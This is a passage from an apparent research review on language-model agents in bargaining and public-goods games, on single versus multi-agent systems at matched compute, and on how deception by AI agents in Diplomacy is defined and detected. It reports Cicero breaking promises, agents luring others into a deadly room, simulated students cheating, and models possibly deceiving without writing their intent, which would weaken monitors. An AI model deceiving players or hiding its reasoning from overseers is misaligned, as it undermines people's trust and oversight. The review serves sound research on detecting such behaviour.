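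As responders, the same models would often accept less than people do. The lowest acceptable offer averaged 0.2% of the money for GPT-5 mini and 10% for the larger Llama, compared with about 27% for people. Only the smaller Llama (36%) and Mistral (47%) had higher thresholds than people. A simulation built from most of these models would therefore understate how many people refuse low offers.

### The same earnings from different bargaining

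Offers in the ultimatum game are easy to compare with published results, but the models may have seen those results in training. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a new game, had 216 people play it, and then gave groups of agents the same starting positions.

Three players trade coloured chips for nine turns. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. The other colours are worth between 10 cents and a dollar, and each player knows only their own values. On each turn, one player proposes a trade and the other two decide whether to accept. A trade can leave both sides better off because players value chips differently, but they have to work out each other's values from the trades each player proposes, accepts and refuses.

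Qian and colleagues also wrote a conventional program, which they call a Bayesian agent, to play the game. It starts with a range of possible values for the other players and rules out values that don't fit the trades those players accept or refuse. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, taking into account the chance that nobody will accept.

The Bayesian agents earned the most. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned about as much as groups of people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents earned less. GPT-4o would seem a good stand-in for a human player if judged by earnings alone.

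But it traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and most of their proposals would have earned them money. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Other players rarely refused these offers. Similarly, the fine-tuned haggling models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment closed nearly every sale. This result shows again that a simulation can match a human total without matching human behaviour.

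### Personas, payoffs and habits

Models might play more like people if researchers gave them more specific roles. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) extended the ultimatum-game experiment to greedy, fair and selfless agents, using six models and 2,700 games. In each game, the agents bargained over a single sum of $10 until the responder accepted an offer or five rounds had passed.

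Pairs of fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy and selfless agents almost always chose strategies that suited their personas, but the amounts they offered and accepted were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues expected. They suggest that training on human preferences moderates the models' behavior. Their standard requires a greedy responder to end up with at least 60% of the money, which may also be too strict, like Sreedhar and Chilton's rule for greedy receivers.

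Yadav and colleagues also prompted some agents to think about what they or the other player believed and wanted, which seemed to bring the agents' play closer to the expected ranges. But most of the differences between reasoning methods did not hold up when the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between runs.

Another approach is to change what agents stand to gain. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia over 100 years. Households upstream get water first. If they irrigate too many fields, households downstream lose their crops and the fish in the lake at the river's end die off.

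The researchers told language-model farmers to be rational (purely selfish), balanced or altruistic. They tried these three personas with three models and two ways of presenting the decision. Selfish farmers usually left the poorest household worse off, but in all 18 combinations that household ended the century in debt. When the researchers instead added a tax that rose with the amount of irrigation, every household prospered and kept both farming and fishing.

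Shi and colleagues conclude that payoffs shape behaviour more effectively than prompts, but their comparison changed more than the payoffs. In the version with the tax, a conventional game-solving program chose how many fields to irrigate. It calculated an equilibrium, a set of choices that no farmer could improve on alone, so it followed the payoffs by design. The experiment does not show that language models would have responded to the same tax. Keeping the village prosperous is also not evidence that the simulated farmers resemble real ones.

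The setting can affect how agents behave, as can the persona and the payoffs. In another part of their public goods research, Sreedhar and colleagues simulated a class whose teacher tried different policies on late work. Strict policies and hard assignments could lead the student agents to cheat, but only after the researchers added a private room where students could talk. The researchers compared this result with anecdotes about real classrooms, not with measurements, so it shows that agents can cheat under these conditions but not how often people would.

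In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether language models respond to payoffs. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*.

If every player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the remaining 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 40(1 − *p*). These outcomes have the same average when *p* is one half, so the group does best to pay nothing when *p* is below one half and to meet the target when *p* is above it. Human groups in earlier experiments reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

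Huynh and colleagues tested five models that companies might use to run many agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of them contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though they could only lose money by doing so. Removing loaded words such as "disaster" from the prompt made no difference. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its share at high risk.

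When the researchers asked separately which of two plans would earn more on average, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but they went on contributing the same amount. Poor arithmetic alone therefore does not explain their behavior. Someone using these agents to predict how people would respond to a growing danger could wrongly conclude that people would not respond at all.

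Not every model behaves this way. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. But the models that do behave this way could be easy to exploit. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who never contributed, so the group could not reach its target. The models could see everyone's past contributions, yet none of them consistently made the best response, which was to stop contributing.

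## Is the gain due to several agents or to more computation?

Much of the improvement that researchers report for teams of agents comes from extra computation. Given similar computation, a single agent usually does about as well as a team or better, though teams do better under some conditions. Nearly all of this research uses tasks with a right answer, so it does not show whether a single agent or a team simulates people better.

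A team normally makes more calls to the model than the single agent it is compared with. If five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, they make ten calls. Comparing their final answer with a single agent's only answer changes both the number of agents and the amount of computation, as happened in the ultimatum game. A matched budget avoids this by giving both systems the same amount of computation, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), calls or cost.

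### More answers without any exchange

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. Someone asks it each question five times and takes the majority answer, which is right if at least three of the five are right. The probability of that is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

Taking a majority vote over five independent answers raises a model's accuracy from 70% to about 84%, although none of the answers influenced another. In practice the gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If all five answers are identical half the time and independent otherwise, accuracy rises only to 76.8%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over five independent answers lowers its accuracy to 32%.

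*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from experiments by Choi, Zhu and Li. Across 14 combinations of models and question sets, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated for two rounds reached 71.5%. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, took less computation than the debate and reached 74.7%.

Even five separate answers are not a matched budget for a five-agent debate, because the debaters also have to read each other's messages. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number of separate answers that would use the same number of tokens is

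*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r*,

where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to reading them in the prompt. The term *KT* counts the calls, and the rest counts the messages that agents read from each other. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate with five agents and three rounds, it used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. It was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a vote among 16 answers, which used fewer tokens. The difference is well within the margin of error.

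### Why passing messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well on the same budget. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that pass between agents in a team. The mutual information I(*Y*; *C*) measures how much seeing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If the agents produce *M* from *C* alone, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

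I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*).

For example, one agent might read ten pages and send a two-sentence summary to another agent, which then answers a question. The summary can leave out the detail needed to answer the question, but it cannot contain evidence that was not in the ten pages.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. An agent that has *C* could always write the summary *M* itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it. It would be right just as often, and it might do better by using the full text.

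This argument applies only when the messages come entirely from *C*, so it does not cover an agent that finds new evidence by searching the web or running a program. It also requires the single agent to make perfect use of *C*, which real models do not do, especially when the text is long or contains misleading material. If the agent effectively works from a degraded version of *C*, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information than the team's messages carry.

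The inequality also applies to the best possible reader, who can extract everything the text implies. A real model can improve by computing for longer on the same text, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all see the same evidence, but points out that it does not imply that debate must do worse than voting when both use the same amount of computation. Experiments are needed to compare the two.

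### Tests on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. They ran the models as single agents and in five kinds of team, and limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, workers each handle one step in turn and pass on their results, and another agent combines the results. In the debate, two agents each answer the question and criticise the other's answer, then a third agent gives the final answer.

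The table shows average accuracy across the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent leads from 500 tokens upward, but its lead over debate is less than a point at the two largest budgets. The sequential team stays about four points behind. The teams lead at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because that budget is too small for either a single agent or a team to reason usefully.

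These budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well below them. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly half as many alone as in the sequential team. The single agent still correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things per question. This sometimes led the team to an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question.

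Teams did better in two other conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to look for ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, which closed much of the gap.

The other condition was badly corrupted text. The sequential team did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in one model's input with random ones. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, and also when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. This result is one reason to test whether teams resist deceptive opponents, although random tokens are a poor proxy for plausible lies.

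### Teams that carry out tasks

Dividing the work among agents might help more on tasks that take many steps than on answering a question. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, using simulated household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The single agent read a description of its surroundings and chose each action. The team added a planner, which set short-term goals, and a critic, which suggested a correction when progress stalled. Every agent ran on the same small model, with 7 billion parameters.

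The researchers used an automatic search to improve the prompts of a single agent and a team of agents, allowing each about the same number of model calls for the search. On 134 new tasks, the single agent succeeded 75.4% of the time and the team 76.9%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and failed seven that the single agent solved, a net difference of two tasks (p = 0.80). A rough 95% interval for the team's advantage, calculated from these counts, runs from about −4 to +7 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit.

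The paper's title is somewhat misleading because the equal budget covered only the search for prompts. During the test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent (32.2 versus 18.0) but still showed no clear advantage. However, the team had fewer chances to improve during the search because each of its practice runs used more calls. When both systems had the same number of practice runs, they both scored 73.9%.

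The extra agents had little effect on what the team did. The planner changed the chosen action in only 14% of its calls and the critic in 41%, and the search found no useful additions to either agent's prompt. With a larger model, the agents might have done more distinct work. In a second test, on 80 online shopping tasks, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent scored 0.245, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.12).

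Weaker agents might gain more from working together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule of thumb that a team helps when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of tasks, and hurts when the single agent solves more. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the team of agents, one talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy.

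They limited how much text the team could write in each conversation, based on how much the single agent had needed. They did not match total tokens, because the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so matching them would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. The team's success rate was 28 points lower than the single agent's on average, and 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent's success rate, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

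Teamwork probably hurts performance less than these figures suggest. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better-designed team might have done much better.

### Where teams win

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also combined the results of nine published studies, covering 516 team configurations. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that were either sampled repeatedly or given the same limit on some resource as the team. Teams beat a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they no longer led when the single agent was sampled repeatedly. The gap was only 1.2 points in the two studies that enforced a shared limit, so the evidence that teams do worse with matched resources is weaker than the overall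 average suggests. The nine studies are also not a random sample, since six were sceptical checks of claims about teams.

Beyond the very small thinking budgets, teams won in three kinds of case:

- **Roughly comparable computation.** In one study, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and another kind of team beat it by 2.7, but the researchers did not match the budget for each question.
- **Outside checks.** A team that experts had designed for one task, with ways to verify its work, scored 96.5%, against 57.0% for a vote among five answers. The voters did not have the same checks, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.
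- **Work that divides into independent parts.** Kim and colleagues found that teams helped with financial research, where agents can look up different things at the same time, and hurt in planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing software with a machine-checked proof that it works. It compared a team, whose agents could prove different parts, with 16 agents that each attempted the whole problem separately. The team solved more problems with Gemini 3 Pro (57.7% against 55.6%) but fewer with Claude 4.5 Opus (66.7% against 74.1%) and GPT-5 (57.7% against 64.6%). The team was allowed 1,024 turns per problem, twice the limit for the separate agents, so its small lead with Gemini might disappear if the budgets were equal.

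A team can also be worth building if it replaces a larger model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models outperformed much larger single models on research and mathematics tasks, even when the large models had direct access to tools. This result is useful for choosing a system, but it cannot show how much the exchange between agents contributed, because the teams and the single agents used different models.

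### When splitting a budget pays

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) work out mathematically when many weak agents should beat one strong agent on the same budget. They consider yes-or-no questions and define an agent's edge over guessing as twice its accuracy minus 1, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.10.

Suppose a single agent's edge grows in proportion to *x*^β as its computation *x* increases. If β is 0.25, doubling the edge takes 16 times as much computation. In the team, agents vote in groups of, say, three, then the groups' results are combined in further votes of three, and so on. With *N* agents, the edge grows roughly as *N*^*s*. While the edge is still small, splitting the computation among more agents eventually gives a larger edge than giving it all to one agent if *s* is greater than β.

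The value of *s* depends on how often agents make the same mistakes and how reliably they understand each other's messages. For groups of three, each level of voting multiplies a small edge by

α = γ [ρ + 1.5 (1 − ρ)], and *s* = ln α / ln 3.

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and γ is the reliability of messages, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The formula gives these values:

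| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Votes misread | α | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 1.125 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0 |

If β is 0.25, the team wins only when its members' errors are close to independent. In the last row, adding more levels of voting eventually reduces the team to guessing. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share many errors, which may help explain why adding more of them often helps little.

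Liu and colleagues also prove that an agent able to read every message would never do worse than a hierarchy of votes, so the hierarchy is useful only because models can read a limited amount at once. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in synthetic simulations, not on working language models. Researchers can therefore use the formula to decide what to measure, but not yet to predict a particular team's results.

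### Accuracy and fidelity

These studies measure accuracy, meaning how often a system gives the right answer or completes its task. A simulation of people needs to match what people do, including their mistakes, so a method that improves accuracy can reduce this fidelity, and vice versa.

Suppose a simulated responder refuses offers of €2 out of €10 75.8% of the time, as people did in the brain-imaging experiment. If researchers run it five times for each offer and keep the majority decision, the refusal rate rises to 90.5%. Majority voting removes variation, which is useful when the variation consists of errors, but real people do differ in how they respond to a low offer.

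The data processing argument has a different implication for simulations. Let *A* be what a character would do and *K* what that character knows. If the choice depends only on *K*, then I(*A*; *C* | *K*) = 0, so the rest of *C*, including what other characters are thinking, does not help predict *A*. An ideal model that sees everything could ignore the rest and do as well as separate agents.

Real models don't reliably ignore information that their characters shouldn't have, as the friend-finding scripts from Zhou and colleagues' experiment showed. Withholding information from separate agents would handicap a team, but it is necessary in a simulation where characters should not know each other's minds. A theorem about the best achievable accuracy therefore cannot establish whether a single agent or several agents simulate people more faithfully.

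An experiment in *PACE* shows how far the two goals can diverge. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. The facts they all saw favoured the wrong candidate, but each agent also privately held some of the facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After debating, the five agents chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases.

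This is a poor result for a team, but the task follows a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus on human groups, which also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and often choose the wrong candidate. A single model that nearly always chose correctly would be a misleading simulation of a committee. The agents may be misleading too, since they may have failed for different reasons or more often than people would. Testing whether they simulate a committee well would require comparing them with human groups doing the same task.

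Fidelity can matter even to researchers interested only in accuracy. Yang and Shi used simulated customers, and in one case the team and the single agent tied with one model playing the customers, but the team led by 10 points with another. They also cite research in which changing the simulated customer raised an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Many simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones, so an agent that does well with them may do worse with the public.

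## What counts as deception in a strategy game, and how is it measured?

Researchers use "deception" to mean several different things in games, and no method measures all of them. Deception rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

In the earlier example, England promises to support a French attack on Belgium but moves its fleet into Brest instead. Whether England lied, deceived France or only broke a promise depends on what England believed and intended, which nobody can see on the board.

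### Four definitions

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that the listener will believe it. James Mahon describes a similar definition as traditional in his survey of the philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). England lied if it already meant to take Brest when it promised France support. The lie doesn't have to work, so England still lied if France doubted the promise. A lie can also turn out to be true, as it would if England promised support insincerely but later gave it because a German threat had made France a useful ally.

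In the strict sense, deception means intentionally and successfully causing a false belief, which is how *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition used by Ward and colleagues (2023). A player can deceive with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. For example, England could truthfully say that its fleet is within reach of Belgium, hoping that France will mistake this for an offer of help.

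Some definitions also include deception by omission. Suppose England promises nothing, but France mentions the planned attack and assumes the fleet will help, as it did last year. England sees the mistake and keeps quiet. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan (1977) count this as deception because England deliberately lets France keep a false belief. They also count leaving someone without a true belief, as Italy would if it knew of England's plan and didn't warn France.

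Casey and colleagues cite Mahon, as well as Chisholm and Feehan, for a broad definition of deception that includes leaving another agent uninformed. Only Chisholm and Feehan clearly support including this. Mahon reports their view but also gives an argument against including it, which is that leaving people uninformed is different from causing them to be mistaken.

A broken promise is the easiest of the four to define, because the definition doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compare the action *a* that a player commits to in a message with the set *A* of orders that the player finally submits:

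BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* is not in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

England committed to supporting the move from Burgundy to Belgium. That order is not among its final orders, so BC = 1.

The definitions give different verdicts on different versions of the story:

| What England did | Lie? | Deception? | Broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised support but always meant to take Brest, and France believed it | yes | yes | yes |
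| The same, but France didn't believe it | yes | no, only an attempt | yes |
| Promised sincerely, then changed its plan without telling France | no | only by omission | yes |
| Promised sincerely, then submitted the wrong order | no | no | yes |
| Promised insincerely, then helped after all | yes | yes, about its intentions | no |
| Hinted at support with a true remark, and France relied on it | no | yes | no |
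| Promised nothing and kept quiet about France's mistake | no | only by omission | no |

When England breaks a promise, its message and its order may not be enough to tell whether it was lying. England might have meant the promise but changed its mind on seeing Brest empty, or picked the wrong line from a list of legal orders. An apology afterwards doesn't settle the matter because, as Wongkamjan and colleagues point out, a player who claims to have typed the wrong order may be lying to cover up a betrayal.

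On one view, a dropped promise counts as deception if the player doesn't announce the change, even without any intent to deceive, because the other player may still be acting on the promise. Meta took a different view of Cicero, its 2022 program for full-press Diplomacy. Members of the Cicero team, posting online as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes changed its mind and didn't follow through on what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) began as a critique of Meta's claim that Cicero was honest. People holding these two views could agree on every message and order in a game and still disagree about whether Cicero had deceived anyone.

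Some philosophers would deny that England lied even in the clearest case. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a lie is a breach of trust, so a speaker cannot lie to someone who, in the speaker's view, has no good reason to believe them. Thomas Carson similarly argues that two cynical negotiators are not lying about their price limits if both expect false claims. Diplomacy players all know that the rules allow deceit, but they still rely on each other's promises, as France did when it left Brest empty. A definition under which nobody in Diplomacy can lie would also be useless for measuring lies. The traditional definition requires the listener to be a person, so researchers have to drop that condition to study lies between AI agents.

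### Comparing messages with orders

The simplest method is to check whether players did what they promised, since researchers have both the messages and the orders. It is harder to work out which orders a message commits a player to. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to translate players' English into a structured notation for who will move or support what. To train it, they had people annotate 8,878 pieces of text from Diplomacy messages. About half (4,412) contained no plan for the game, and only 598 gave all the details. The others left out something, such as which unit would move, that a reader would have to infer from the board.

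In a test on about 4,800 messages, the resulting detector of broken promises had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71, meaning that 51% of the messages it flagged really were broken promises and that it flagged 71% of all broken promises. For every 100 messages it flagged, there would be about 72 broken promises, of which it would catch 51. Counting flagged messages would therefore overstate the number of broken promises by nearly 40%, and almost half of the messages counted would not be broken promises.

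The detector looked back only one message, so it could miss a promise that players worked out over a long conversation. It also missed promises that didn't involve a particular order. In one game, Italy agreed to work with Turkey against Austria as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but "work with Turkey" is not an order, so the detector had nothing to compare.

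Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag sincere promises that a player later abandoned or broke by mistake, and it would miss insincere promises that the player happened to keep.

### Comparing messages with private notes

Language-model agents often keep notes that other players cannot see, like the diaries in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness. A plan in England's diary to promise support and then take Brest would be good evidence of a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) accept in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the deception label is generally unambiguous when a model clearly writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive.

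But a diary without such a plan is not good evidence of honesty, because models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces their answers. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain how this could spoil a test of a deception detector. If researchers label a case as deceptive only when the model has written down its intent, a detector that simply reacts to words about deceiving would do very well, and nobody would learn whether it could catch deception that the model had not written down. Smith and colleagues expect unwritten deception to become more of a concern if models learn to plan more without writing, to write their reasoning in code, or to reason without ordinary language.

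Notes prompted by the harness may be even less reliable. Casey and colleagues collected "private thoughts" from their agents but left them out of the scoring, because they are also prompted output and the recording is not hidden from the model.

The notes also may not cause the moves. Researchers could test this by changing "take Brest" in England's diary to "support France" and running the turn again. If the fleet still went to Brest, the original note probably didn't cause the move.

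Cicero provides more direct evidence of its plans because its language model writes messages from a set of intended moves, which researchers can log. If Cicero promises to support France, they can see whether it was planning to do so when it wrote the message. They would still need its later plans to find out when and why its plan changed.

### Asking the players

Human players can report whether they are lying. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had Diplomacy players label each message they sent as true or a lie, and say whether they thought each message they received was a lie. Across the 12 games, senders labeled 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%.

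Senders label a message when they send it, so their labels can separate a promise they never meant to keep from one they later dropped, which orders alone cannot do. But the labels depend on players' willingness to admit their lies and on what they consider a lie. Peskov and colleagues told their players that a lie is a statement the speaker knows to be false and makes to deceive the listener. In later games, Wongkamjan and colleagues also let players mark broken commitments, hedging about alliances and anything else they felt was deceptive, so the rates from the two studies are not strictly comparable. *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains a lie detector on the data from Peskov and colleagues, treats messages without a lie label as a mixture of honest and deceptive ones.

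The sender labels also show that comparing messages with orders can miss many lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the lies by type and found that only 286, about a third, were about moves. Smaller groups involved feigned loyalty, false excuses or withheld information, and more than half of all the lies were classed as "other".

Receivers' labels measure suspicion, which is a poor guide to deception. For their 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with a few people and several copies of Cicero. People sent one another 2,276 messages. Senders marked 45 of these as lies and receivers suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the lies.

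Researchers could also ask AI agents to label their own messages, but those labels would be model output too, with the same weakness as the agents' private notes.

### Judge models

A judge model can label far more messages than people have time to read, but it can also make mistakes about the game that a competent player would not. *Should I Trust You?* gives an example from a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. France truthfully told another player that it was supporting a move into the western Mediterranean. The judge also had a prediction that a French army in Munich would hold its position. The judge misread this hold as an attack on Germany, decided France was contradicting itself, and labelled the honest message deceptive.

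A judge that knew the rules better could still mistake an error for a betrayal. If it sees only England's promise and the move to Brest, it cannot tell whether England meant to submit a different order.

Casey and colleagues limited what their judge models had to decide. In their game, one of four agents knows which of four rooms is deadly. Three judge models from different developers labelled the content of each message without knowing which agent was informed, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined these labels with the game log to sort the informed agent's behaviour into one of eight categories, such as disclosing the danger or luring others into the deadly room.

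The labels from all three judges led to the same category in 346 of 392 runs (88%). This suggests the judges are consistent, but they could agree because they make the same mistakes. Three people also classified 24 of the runs, and on average they chose the same category as the software 85% of the time. With only 24 runs, a rough 95% interval is 66% to 94%.

Casey and colleagues also had to choose whether to judge the messages an agent wrote or the messages other players received. Their software cut off long messages and delivered some late, so an agent could write an honest warning that nobody saw in time. The choice changed the category of 13 of the 392 runs. A study of intent should use the messages as written, while a study of harm to the other players should use them as received.

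### Asking who gains if the proposal is believed

Skilled players also ask whether an offer is too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* turns this question into a method called CTRL-D, which uses Cicero's value function to estimate how well each player will do after a given set of orders.

Player *j* proposes that player *i* carry out the orders *â*ᵢ, and promises to carry out *â*ⱼ in return. Without the proposal, *i* would have chosen *a*ᵢ. If *j* is deceiving *i*, *j* will choose *a*ⱼ. With *u* standing for a player's estimated future reward, the method calculates three quantities:

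- **Bait** = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ), or how much the receiver gains by accepting if the proposer keeps the promise.
- **Switch** = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), or how much worse off the receiver is if the proposer breaks the promise.
- **Edge** = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), or how much a proposer who breaks the promise gains from having been believed.

To see how this works, move the French army from Burgundy to Picardy, which borders both Belgium and Brest. France can now either attack Belgium with English support, as England proposes, or go to Brest to guard it. If both countries move to Brest, neither gets in. Counting only the centres gained or lost this turn, the outcomes are:

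| France's order | England supports the attack | England moves to Brest |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Belgium | France +1, England 0 | France −1, England +1 |
| Guard Brest | France 0, England 0 | France 0, England 0 |

The bait is 1 − 0 = 1, so France has something to gain from the proposal. The switch is 1 − (−1) = 2, so France has more to lose from a betrayal. The edge is 1 − 0 = 1, and England gets it only if France believes the proposal. Cicero's value function would also estimate the effects on later turns.

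These numbers measure temptation, so they would be the same even if England were sincere. CTRL-D therefore trains a small neural network on both these numbers and the wording of the message, which an older language model called BERT converts into numbers. The network predicts whether the sender had marked the message as a lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. They compared it with two versions of a system using Llama 3.1 8B, which received the message, the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. In one version, Llama directly classified the message as deceptive or not. In the other, the system flagged a message if at least as many of the proposed orders conflicted with Cicero's prediction as agreed with it. They also compared the method with an earlier neural network from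 Peskov and colleagues.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. Llama's direct judgments caught more than half of the lies but wrongly flagged 412 honest messages. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have given a precision of about 0.08, so Llama did little better than chance. It also tended to treat any difference from Cicero's predicted orders as deception, although a player usually has many reasonable orders. Llama 3.1 8B was small even when it was new, so its result is weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would do.

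CTRL-D's one false alarm shows the limit of measuring a player's incentive to deceive. Germany kept its promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre, even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

The software could not have caught 41 of the 61 lies it missed, because it had no explicit proposal and therefore no orders whose value it could estimate. The method also needs a strong program that can evaluate positions. Cicero does this for Diplomacy, but no comparable program exists for most negotiations.

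On a larger set of games between people and Cicero, CTRL-D's precision fell to 0.727. The senders had not labeled their messages in these games, so reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing the promises with the final orders. The lower figure is therefore the share of flagged messages that contained broken promises, some of which may have been sincere.

### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

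Testing any of these methods requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues, writing about deception detectors in general, argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet simply because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would play differently if that belief changed. A language model that promises support and then attacks could be doing either. Researchers can look for a difference by changing what the target believes. If England's agent makes the same false promise after France has announced that it won't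 trust England and will guard Brest, the promise looks more like a habit than a plan.

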